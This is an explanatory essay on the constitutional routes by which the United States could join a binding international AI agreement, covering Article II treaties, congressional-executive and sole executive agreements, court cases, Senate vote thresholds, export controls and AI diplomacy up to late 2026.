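# How the United States could join a binding AI agreement without a two-thirds Senate vote

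## How does the United States bind itself to other countries, and what has it agreed on AI so far?

Article II of the United States Constitution lets the president make treaties "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", provided two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 senators are present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Most US agreements with other governments never go through that vote. Presidents make them with the approval of ordinary majorities in Congress or on their own authority, and these agreements still bind the United States under international law. A binding agreement on advanced AI would have to take one of these routes.

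The word "treaty" causes much confusion because it has two meanings. International lawyers use the broad one, from Article 2(1)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end agreements. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so an exchange of letters, a protocol or a memorandum can qualify. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar bound both states. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but its courts and executive branch treat much of the text as a statement of customary law, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress.

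In US constitutional law, "treaty" has the narrower meaning of an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have consented. It is easiest to call this an "Article II treaty" and to use "international agreement" for anything binding between states. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty under international law but an executive agreement under US constitutional law, because President Obama joined it without seeking the Senate's consent.

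### From negotiation to entry into force

The executive branch negotiates agreements with other countries. The Constitution calls for the Senate's "advice" on treaties, which once suggested a larger role for senators. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate in person to consult it about treaties with the Southern Indians, and observers reported that he left vowing never to do it again. Later presidents mostly negotiated first and asked for the Senate's consent afterwards. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court wrote that the president alone has the power to negotiate treaties.

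States end the negotiation by signing the agreement. A few agreements bind a state as soon as its representative signs, if the text says so. Most major modern agreements require a further step, and signing them means only that the government accepts the wording and may go on to join. Under the Vienna Convention, a signatory also has a modest duty not to defeat the agreement's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not become a party.

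For an Article II treaty, the president next sends the text to the Senate, which has no deadline for voting. Senators can attach conditions to their consent. A reservation changes what the United States owes under the treaty, an understanding records how the United States reads a provision, and a declaration states the Senate's position on a related matter. The president cannot ratify without accepting these conditions. Senators can also demand changes to the text itself, which then need the other parties' agreement. In 1795, they insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty about trade with the British West Indies, and Britain ratified without objecting.

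The president ratifies treaties after the Senate consents, although newspapers often write that the Senate ratifies them. To ratify, the president exchanges a formal instrument with the other country or deposits one with whoever keeps the treaty's records. The agreement then enters into force on the terms it sets, often once a fixed number of states have ratified it, and only then is the country a party. The process can take decades. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948, and the United States did not ratify it until 1988.

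### The routes and who must approve them

| Form | Approval needed inside the United States | Binding under international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, then ratification by the president | Yes | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | An ordinary statute or joint resolution of both houses | Yes | North American Free Trade Agreement |
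| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, on the president's own constitutional powers | Yes | Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 |
| Nonbinding instrument | The executive branch alone | No | Helsinki Accords, 1975 |

Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement before or after it is negotiated. To approve one in advance, Congress passes a statute that empowers the president to make agreements of a certain kind, and it need not vote on the resulting text. Congress did this as early as 1792, when it authorized the postmaster general to arrange the exchange of letters with foreign post offices. More recently, the CLOUD Act of 2018 let the executive branch make data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. To approve an agreement afterward, Congress passes a statute accepting the finished text, as it did in 2020 for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Lawyers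 still dispute whether congressional-executive agreements can lawfully do everything an Article II treaty can. The claim that they can is known as interchangeability.

A sole executive agreement rests on powers that the Constitution gives the president directly, such as commanding the armed forces or recognizing foreign governments. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements when they settled financial claims between countries, but how far the power extends beyond that is contested. Presidents also make agreements under the authority of an earlier Article II treaty, such as the lease of the naval base at Guantanamo Bay, which rests on a 1903 treaty. That option is of little use here because the United States has no Article II treaty on AI.

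The executive branch makes the initial choice of which form an agreement should take, using an internal State Department procedure called Circular 175. Officials weigh eight considerations, including how far the agreement commits the nation as a whole, whether it needs new legislation, what the United States did in similar cases, and what Congress prefers.

Nonbinding instruments need no vote, but they can still matter a good deal. The Helsinki Accords, which 35 states signed during the Cold War, covered borders and human rights without creating any legal obligations. It is sometimes hard to tell a nonbinding document from a binding one. State Department regulations, as Mulligan described them in 2023, presumed that an arrangement was binding if its text did not address the question, unless clear evidence showed that the parties intended otherwise. Officials also considered the document's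 form and how specific its provisions were.

Until September 2023, Congress had no general right to see nonbinding instruments. A law that took effect that month requires the executive branch to report and publish those likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy. It exempts instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which is a large exemption where military AI is concerned.

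Article II treaties have become the exception. According to an often-repeated figure, about 94% of US international agreements from 1946 to 1999 took another form. Mulligan reports a looser estimate from legal commentators of more than 90%, without giving a period. These percentages can mislead because they count a minor postal arrangement the same as a major trade pact and obscure large differences between subjects. Agreements on mutual defense, extradition, human rights, taxation and arms control have traditionally gone to the Senate in all or many cases, and an agreement limiting military AI would look much like arms control.

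### Binding the country and binding a company

An international agreement creates obligations between governments, but whether US courts will enforce one of its provisions depends largely on whether that provision is "self-executing". A self-executing treaty provision becomes domestic law when it enters into force. It ranks with federal statutes, above state law and below the Constitution. A provision that is not self-executing still binds the United States under international law, but US courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes implementing legislation. The same distinction applies to executive agreements.

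*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that an obligation can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in its courts. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals, whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. Nobody in the case denied that this ruling bound the United States internationally. But the Supreme Court held that it was not enforceable domestic law, because the treaties behind it were not self-executing and Congress had passed no statute to carry it out. The decision allowed Texas to execute José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

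Suppose the United States promised other governments that no company on its soil would train an AI model above a certain size without an inspection. If a developer did so anyway, the United States would be in breach and its partners could protest, but the developer would probably have broken no US law. To act against the developer, a prosecutor or regulator would need a statute that defines the duty, names an agency to police it and sets a penalty. Sometimes an older statute gives an agency enough power, and the president can carry out the promise without returning to Congress. Otherwise, both houses must pass a new one, even if 67 senators have already consented to the treaty. Only Congress can appropriate any money the promise requires.

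### AI diplomacy up to December 2026

Of the AI texts the United States has signed, only the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is clearly designed to bind its parties. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that opens some of its conventions to non-members. Parties to this one commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights and democratic processes. The convention exempts national security, and each party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or address their conduct through other measures.

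The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 and left office four months later without sending it to the Senate. Because the United States has not ratified the convention, it is a signatory but not a party. A later president could seek the Senate's consent, take no action, or announce that the United States will not join, as the Bush administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

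Under President Trump, the United States has conducted AI diplomacy through declarations and summit understandings. The largest project is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. According to ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025 and 25 had signed by August 2026. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is little more than a page long. Its signatories "affirm", "recognize" and "believe", and they "intend" to strengthen cooperation or "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology. The text has no clause on ratification, entry into force or legal status. Under the State Department's presumption, the lack of a clause on legal status might count in favor of a binding agreement. But the declaration's form and lack of specificity make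 it plainly nonbinding, and it is hard to find a sentence in it that a government could be shown to have broken.

On November 15, 2026, a smaller group went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten signatories were the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), though some reports give the total as nine. They set out a shared way of identifying the technologies and infrastructure that need protection, and proposed five working groups. The State Department described the result as "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The signatories call for enforcing their own national policies, which suggests that they created no new international duties. This declaration, too, is almost certainly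 nonbinding.

Funding for Pax Silica is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund and said it would work with Congress on it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from the records it examined how much of that money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

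The United States has put less in writing with China. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced in separate statements that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned to hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the Chinese statement "light on details". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding, according to the same report, but that memorandum covers crisis communications between their militaries. The governments announced no signed text for the AI channel, and parallel press statements are weak evidence that either meant to take on a legal obligation. The channel could still be useful, since a hotline depends on someone answering it and a treaty would do little to guarantee that.

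The understanding on military AI that followed in November has even less substance. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what they had agreed on CNBC on November 20. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the commitment more narrowly, as one about major military strikes, and adds that neither government has explained how it would work. The difference matters because armed forces use software for many decisions short of a strike, and a promise about "any" of them would reach into logistics and air defense. Bessent's account in a television interview does not establish which version the two leaders meant,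 or that the understanding is a binding agreement. If the governments do write it down, the defense exemption in the 2023 reporting law could keep the text from Congress.

On September 23, the day before the Washington summit, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators wrote to Trump asking for more from the talks with Xi. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, the committee's Democrats described the letter as a call for a "formal agreement." In the passages the Democrats published, the senators ask for talks on standards for developing and testing AI models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying that each side complies. Such verification is usually part of a binding agreement. The senators don't say in those passages whether they would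 want to vote on the result as an Article II treaty, pass it as a statute with the House, or leave it to the president. A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, and 17 senators signed the letter.

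## Can Congress approve by ordinary majorities what the Constitution gives to two-thirds of the Senate?

Congress has approved international agreements by ordinary majorities for decades, and no court has stopped it. It is less certain that the Constitution allows this for every subject, and the doubt is greatest for agreements that resemble disarmament.

The best-known case is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the leaders of the United States, Mexico and Canada signed in December 1992. In November 1993 the House approved it by 234 votes to 200 and the Senate by 61 to 38. If NAFTA had been submitted as a treaty under Article II, the House would not have voted, and the agreement would have needed 66 votes with the same 99 senators present, five more than it received. *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (Ackerman and Golove, 1995) points out that hardly anyone noticed the Senate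 vote because the real battle was in the House.

### Did the rule change in the 1940s?

The law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defend the NAFTA procedure, but they trace it to the late 1930s and early 1940s rather than to the founders. In their account, which the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway sets out in *Treaties' End* (2008), presidents, Congress, the courts and legal scholars came to accept in those years that both houses could approve an agreement in place of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and many people did not want a minority of senators to wreck the next peace as well. In 1945 the House debated a constitutional amendment to replace the two-thirds rule with a majority vote in both houses. The amendment failed, in part because many members thought they could get the same result by passing statutes.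 That year majorities in both houses approved the Bretton Woods Agreement, the foundation of the postwar economic order.

Ackerman and Golove consider this a legitimate constitutional change made without a formal amendment. American judges give weight to settled practice where the Constitution is vague, but the evidence that Congress knowingly settled the question in 1945 is weak. Hathaway, who agrees with much of their conclusion, found mostly confusion in the House debate. One member called the line between executive agreements and treaties "pretty narrow and confused". The failed amendment can also be read as evidence against Ackerman and Golove's view, since people usually propose an amendment because they think the existing text prevents what they want to do.

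Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, attacked both their method and their conclusion in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995). The Constitution prescribes a procedure for making treaties without stating that it is the only one, but Tribe argues that this silence doesn't create a second. The Constitution doesn't state that its procedure for passing laws is the only one either, and nobody infers that Congress may invent another.

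Tribe argues from the Constitution's structure that the two-thirds rule protected Southerners in a way that a simple majority in each house would not have. At the founding, they feared that the new government would give up navigation rights on the Mississippi in exchange for trading privileges that mostly helped the North. Tribe adds that if approving an agreement is ordinary legislation, two-thirds of each house could approve one over the president's veto, even though the president represents the country abroad.

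Hathaway has a good answer to the point about the veto. Congress can pass a statute, but only the president can tell another government that the United States accepts an agreement, so neither can make an agreement alone. Tribe's argument from silence is harder to dismiss, but his main difficulty is saying which agreements are "treaties". Article I forbids the states to enter any "treaty, alliance, or confederation" but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. The founders therefore knew of international agreements that were not treaties, but nobody now knows where they drew the line. According to *Exclusive Treaty Power Revisited*, a journal article on the dispute, linguistic analysis does not produce a clear line either.

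Tribe offered no general test, though he thought the answer must depend on an agreement's effect on state or national sovereignty. By that standard, an agreement that sent foreign inspectors into American data centers would probably need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Tribe had changed his mind since 1988, when his treatise described the joint-resolution route as "coextensive with the treaty power".

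### Dividing the subjects, or sending nearly everything to both houses

John Yoo, another law professor, took a middle position in *Laws as Treaties?* (2001). According to Hathaway, he argued that an agreement must go through both houses if Congress could regulate its subject at home, so that the House keeps its say over domestic law. An agreement must go to the Senate as a treaty if its subject lies outside Congress's powers, or if the president and Congress hold competing powers over it. Yoo included arms control among the subjects that require a treaty because the president commands the armed forces.

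Under Yoo's division, a limit on commercial AI developers would go to both houses and a limit on military AI would go to the Senate. A serious agreement with China might well cover both, since the same model can write software for a bank and plan an air campaign. It is unclear how his division would apply to such an agreement, except perhaps by splitting it in two.

Hathaway tested these theories against what the government did between 1980 and 2000. She counted 375 Article II treaties and 2,744 executive agreements that the president had not obviously made on his own authority alone. The second figure is an upper bound on the number authorized by Congress, because she did not trace the legal authority for 782 of them. Without those, agreements authorized by Congress still outnumbered treaties by more than five to one.

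Her counts fit neither side well. She found 43 treaties and 77 congressional-executive agreements on investment, and 5 and 19 on nuclear safety and technology, so both forms cover subjects that a strict division would assign to only one. But extradition and human rights agreements went only to the Senate, as did all 15 significant arms control agreements of those years. In addition, 35% of the treaties were multilateral, compared with 6% of the executive agreements.

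Routine business such as mail and food aid also inflates these totals, and Congress had authorized most of the executive agreements in broad terms well in advance. Hathaway lists only nine statutes that approved a finished agreement, one of them from 2006, though she expects she missed some. A new agreement restricting a leading industry would resemble those nine more than the other 2,700.

Hathaway proposes sending nearly all agreements to both houses after the president has negotiated them, and she does not accept advance permission as an equal substitute. Her main reason is democratic, since agreements now reach deep into domestic law, yet the treaty process leaves out the House and lets senators who represent about 8% of the population block a treaty. The Senate also has no deadline, so treaties pile up. In January 2008, 48 were waiting, the oldest since 1949. The Senate has voted down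 only 21 treaties in its history, 12 of which had majority support, but Hathaway argues that most of the damage does not appear in this record because presidents do not negotiate or submit treaties they expect the Senate to reject. She also thinks agreements approved by both houses are more reliable commitments.

The political scientist Robert Dahl observed that an international commitment can constrain later majorities, which is a reason to require more than a slim majority today, though Dahl himself preferred the route through both houses. The larger weakness in Hathaway's case is that most of it concerns policy. Her reasons should persuade a president who is free to choose between the two routes, but Tribe claims that the Constitution doesn't allow that choice. Her legal answer is that Congress's powers are now so broad that they cover almost any agreement. She would keep the treaty process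 for ceding territory, extraditing American citizens and anything else beyond Congress's powers.

### What courts and government lawyers have said

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often cite. Its Third Restatement of foreign relations law (1987) noted the old argument that some agreements can be made only as treaties and added: "Scholarly opinion has rejected that view." But under the same notes, a congressional-executive agreement must in principle fall within the powers of Congress and the president. The Fourth Restatement (2018) covered Article II treaties and left executive agreements for later drafting.

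The Justice Department has been more careful. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Whether Uruguay Round Agreements Required Ratification as a Treaty* (1994) that a statute was enough to approve the agreements from the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization. The office relied on Congress's express power over foreign commerce and on decades of practice by both elected branches. In a footnote, it declined to endorse full interchangeability and accepted that some agreements may have to be treaties. It went further in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), advising that Congress can authorize the president to change an arms control treaty substantially by executive agreement, without the Senate's separate consent. That advice helps a president who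 wants to take an AI agreement to both houses, but the office's opinions do not bind courts.

The courts have mostly avoided this question. Labor unions and a nonprofit that promotes American-made goods sued to have NAFTA declared void because the Senate had never approved it by two-thirds. A district judge upheld the agreement in 1999. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit held in *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001) that the plaintiffs could sue, but it refused to decide whether NAFTA had to be a treaty. It called this a "political question", meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, and vacated the district judge's ruling. The plaintiffs had argued that "major and significant" agreements must be treaties, but the judges saw no workable way to apply that standard. They also worried about disrupting relations with Mexico and Canada, and noted that no senator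 had claimed that the Senate alone had the power to approve NAFTA. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

The NAFTA decision would protect an AI agreement less than it protects a trade pact. The judges confined it to commercial agreements, relied on Congress's express power over foreign trade, and said that some agreements may well require the Senate's consent. A later court could distinguish the case fairly easily if a group of senators formally objected to an AI agreement, or if the agreement's main purpose were military. A developer facing penalties under the implementing legislation would be an obvious challenger. In the NAFTA case, the government argued that the implementing statute would survive even if the agreement fell. The judges disagreed, partly because some of the statute's provisions depended on the agreement by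 their own terms. Congress could reduce this risk by writing AI duties that apply whether or not the agreement is valid.

### Counting the votes

| Route | Senate, if all 100 vote | House, if all 435 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 | No vote |
| Ordinary bill approving an agreement | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 218 |
| Bill under fast-track rules | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 218 |

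Opponents of an ordinary bill can usually keep debate open until 60 senators vote to close it, so the gap between a bill and a treaty is smaller than the phrase "simple majority" suggests. NAFTA had 61 votes in the Senate, one more than the number needed to end debate. Hathaway ranked the senators of 2005 and 2006 on a standard scale of ideology, where higher scores are more conservative. Counting from the liberal end, the 51st senator scored 0.22, the 60th 0.34 and the 67th 0.43. Going from 51 votes to 60 therefore covers more than half of the ideological distance between a bare majority and the two-thirds needed for a treaty. The last seven votes can still be very hard to find in a polarized Senate.

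Fast-track rules let a bill pass the Senate without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Congress created them for trade in 1974, and they guarantee a vote on a bill that neither house can amend. The bill includes a provision approving the agreement and makes any changes to domestic law that the agreement requires. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the approving provision makes the result a congressional-executive agreement. This process suits AI well because one vote could approve the agreement and enact the rules that bind companies. But the 1974 procedure covers trade agreements, so Congress would have to create a version for AI, and opponents could filibuster the bill that created it.

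Adding the House can also make approval harder. A treaty needs no House votes, while NAFTA needed 218 and got 234. The committees differ too. Treaties go to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but bills usually go to the committees that handle their subject, which for AI would probably include Commerce.

### Does Congress have power over training and chips?

The route through both houses works only if Congress has power over the subject. It plainly has power over chips, because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states, and companies sell chips across national and state borders.

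Training a model is less obviously commerce, because a company could do it inside one building and sell nothing. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on cannabis even as applied to home-grown cannabis that had never entered interstate commerce. A large training run is more closely connected to the national economy than a few home-grown plants, since it uses chips and electricity bought on large markets to make a product for sale. The Court did strike down a federal ban on guns near schools in 1995, and in 2000 a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court, because neither concerned economic activity. In 2012, a majority of justices agreed that the commerce power does not let Congress force people to buy health insurance. A cap on training would probably survive because it regulates economic activity and forces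 nobody into a market, though no court has ruled on one.

If the Supreme Court narrowed the commerce power, the treaty route would regain an advantage. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Court held that a treaty can support federal laws that Congress could not otherwise pass. Neither route is exempt from the Bill of Rights, so a developer could argue that a training limit violates free speech whether the limit came from a treaty or a statute.

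Military AI raises a different problem. Congress has the power to raise armies and maintain a navy, so it can certainly legislate on what they use. But the president commands them, and Yoo reserved arms control for the Senate because of this overlap.

### Arms control by statute

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, codified in the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter, restricts how the United States can agree to limit its weapons. Under the current text, no action under that chapter "or any other Act" may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless the obligation takes the form of an Article II treaty or Congress authorizes it by "further affirmative legislation". An earlier version, in the Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, lacked the words "militarily significant", so it also covered minor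 limits.

A ban on certain autonomous weapons would probably fall under this rule if the armed forces had or wanted them in any number. A cap on commercial training probably would not, because it limits companies rather than the armed forces, but a cap low enough to hold back the models the Pentagon buys is harder to classify. The promise that Treasury Secretary Bessent described in November, to keep humans involved in military decisions, is also hard to classify. It restricts how forces use their weapons without reducing the weapons themselves, though the broad version could slow air defenses enough to be militarily significant.

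None of this would block an AI agreement that both houses approved by a new statute, since that statute would satisfy the rule. The act also gives some support to approval by statute, because Congress has treated ordinary legislation as an acceptable way to approve arms limits since 1961. That is hard to reconcile with Yoo's view that such limits must be treaties. But Congress cannot settle the extent of its own powers, and a court could disagree with its view.

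Congress has used the statutory route for a major arms agreement once. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow. President Nixon sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, to the Senate. Both houses approved the other, the SALT I interim agreement, by joint resolution. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The interim agreement shows that Congress and a president can limit the country's most important weapons by statute, and that a rival power will accept the result. It is a weaker precedent for a lasting AI agreement because the two governments meant it as a stopgap until they could negotiate a permanent treaty. Even Louis Henkin, a leading defender of the view that the two routes are interchangeable, warned that doubts might arise if a president used the statutory route for "a major alliance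 or disarmament arrangement". A worldwide ban on superintelligence would come close to that description.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would authorize

One bill already links domestic AI limits to international agreements. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. These provisions would enact much of the domestic law needed to implement an agreement before any agreement existed.

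The bill's international provisions are much less detailed. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, according to the summary, the bill would make it US policy "to pursue international agreements" against superintelligence and require the new department to work with the State Department on them. The sponsors don't mention any power for the president to conclude a binding agreement without returning to Congress. The bill also couldn't approve a finished text, since none exists.

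Executive branch lawyers might still try to read an instruction to pursue agreements as permission to make them. They would have some precedent. A 1990 aviation security law directed the Secretary of State to enter negotiations, and Hathaway treats it as apparently authorizing the agreements that followed. But she reads the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which discusses international agreements, as giving no authority to enter them. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that authorizes the president to conclude agreements within stated limits or requires that any agreement come back to both houses. Without that sentence, the bill would be a weak basis for an agreement that also limited the military's systems. The 1961 act calls for legislation that authorizes such limits, and a general policy of seeking agreements probably doesn't authorize them.

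## How much of an AI agreement could a president make and carry out alone?

A president could make many commitments to other governments on AI without asking Congress. Carrying them out would be harder, because a sole executive agreement provides weak authority for imposing new duties on private companies and cannot override a statute. To force AI developers to act, a president would have to rely mostly on laws that Congress passed for other purposes.

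The Constitution does not mention executive agreements. Presidents base them on their powers to command the armed forces and recognize foreign governments, and on a broad reading of Article II's grant of "the executive Power". According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has recently cited Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, agreements on US forces in Ecuador and Paraguay, and the multilateral agreement that set up the Board of Peace. For the Board of Peace it cited only the "conduct of foreign relations", a phrase that Article II does not contain. A president who applied the same view to AI could sign a binding agreement without a vote, but American courts might give it little or no effect.

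### What the Supreme Court has allowed

The leading cases are mostly about money. When President Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet government assigned to the United States its claims to the American assets of Russian companies it had nationalized. *United States v. Belmont* (1937) concerned a Russian metal company's deposit with a New York banker, and *United States v. Pink* (1942) concerned the New York assets of a Russian insurer. The Supreme Court sided with the federal government both times, although the Senate had not consented to the deal and New York's policy was against it. It treated the assignment as part of recognizing a foreign government, which is the president's job.

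*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the Iran hostage crisis. To free the hostages, the United States agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. An engineering firm that said Iran owed it more than $3 million objected. The Supreme Court found that no statute authorized the president to suspend the lawsuits, but it upheld the suspension because presidents had long settled such claims and Congress had accepted the practice.

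In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court went further by a vote of five to four. California had ordered insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The president had agreed with Germany to handle claims on such policies through a German fund. The Court struck down the California law because it interfered with that approach, even though the agreement did not expressly override state law. The decision could help a president whose AI agreement conflicted with a state's rules for AI developers, but it does not support imposing new federal duties on those developers.

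In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president alone could not turn an unenforceable treaty obligation into domestic law. President George W. Bush had ordered state courts to carry out the international ruling on the 51 Mexican prisoners. The Court confined its earlier claims-settlement cases to a "narrow set of circumstances" backed by a "particularly longstanding practice". Presidents have no comparable practice of using executive agreements to tell American companies what they may build.

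A president has even less power to carry out an agreement that conflicts with a statute. Courts often use a scale from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports because the executive branch had ignored the procedure Congress had set for restricting them. The court added that the power over foreign commerce belongs to Congress, though the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) notes that this statement may have been unnecessary to the decision.

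### Finding authority in old statutes

Presidents can often avoid relying on Article II alone by making an agreement without a new vote in Congress and saying that an existing statute supports it. One study that the Congressional Research Service cites counted 1,225 such agreements on trade. The service calls them "hybrid" because presidents claim they rest partly on powers Congress has delegated, though Congress has not specifically approved them.

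The US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement of 2019 is the closest precedent for an AI agreement. It covers data flows, source code and cryptography, and the first Trump administration called it an "executive agreement" without saying what legal authority it relied on. In 2011, the Obama administration had justified an anti-counterfeiting agreement more fully, arguing that Congress had nothing to approve because existing copyright and trademark law already met the agreement's terms. Some members of Congress replied that this confused the power to carry out an agreement with the power to make one. Their objection has merit, because an agency may have the power to write a rule but not to promise a foreign government that the rule will stay. If a later Congress changed the rule, the United States could be in breach.

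Congress acted on this objection after the Biden administration signed a binding trade agreement with Taiwan in June 2023 without submitting it for approval. The agreement covered customs, regulation and corruption. Congress passed a statute approving it anyway, but the statute declares that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements" without Congress's approval, and it requires a new act for any further agreement under the same initiative. President Biden objected to provisions that gave Congress a role in the negotiations, but not to the requirement of approval. Congress has made no similar declaration about AI, but an AI agreement that regulated the chip trade could look enough like a trade agreement for opponents to cite the Taiwan statute against it.

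In 2025 the Trump administration avoided the problem by making nonbinding trade deals. Its May deal with the United Kingdom is explicitly not legally binding, but it promises a quota of 100,000 British cars at a 10% tariff. Trump carried out parts of the deal by executive order, using tariff powers the administration claimed under existing statutes. The July deal with the European Union, which the EU also described as nonbinding, capped most tariffs at 15%. A president could likewise make China a specific but nonbinding promise about AI and carry it out using the powers existing statutes provide.

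A president could also ask American AI developers for voluntary pledges to match a promise from the Chinese government. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), a federal appeals court considered a similar arrangement, in which foreign steel producers promised the US government that they would limit their exports. The court upheld it because nobody could enforce the promises. The weakness of such pledges is that a developer could break one without breaking the law.

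### Export controls and the tariff ruling

Export controls are the strongest existing tool for carrying out an AI agreement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of chips, software and technology on national security and foreign policy grounds. The law also counts sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which affects AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers.

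On June 12, 2026, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which the national security law site Lawfare published that October. The models returned on July 1. The episode shows how much pressure an administration can apply without a new statute, but a company's compliance doesn't establish how far a court would let the existing export control statute reach. The law also requires an export, so the department would have little to regulate if a developer trained a model in Texas with American staff and kept it there.

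The Supreme Court's recent decision on tariffs makes it riskier to stretch these laws. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The 1977 statute lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" or "prohibit" imports and exports in which foreigners have an interest. The majority found that taxing imports was different in kind from the powers the statute lists. It also called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow", which weakens the best precedent for inferring presidential power from Congress's silence.

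The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic and political significance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts and two others relied on the doctrine, three justices in the majority thought it unnecessary, and the three dissenters would not extend it to a foreign affairs statute like IEEPA. None of these positions had a majority, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the doctrine would apply to an AI agreement.

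A ban on chip exports to countries outside an AI agreement should survive under either approach, because the statutes expressly allow the government to prohibit exports. A domestic training cap based on the same statutes probably would not survive, and a signed agreement with China would not help it much. The government had told the Supreme Court that international agreements reached in reliance on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion, and Roberts treated those stakes as a reason to doubt that Congress had granted the power to impose them.

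After the Supreme Court rejected one statute as a basis for his tariffs, Trump immediately turned to a provision of a 1974 trade law that allows a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days. By July, the administration had tried several other legal routes (Kurtzleben 2026, *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat*). A determined president could also look for other statutes to support an AI agreement, but Congress has passed far fewer laws about training runs than about tariffs.

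### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a full draft of an agreement to prevent that, which the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used.

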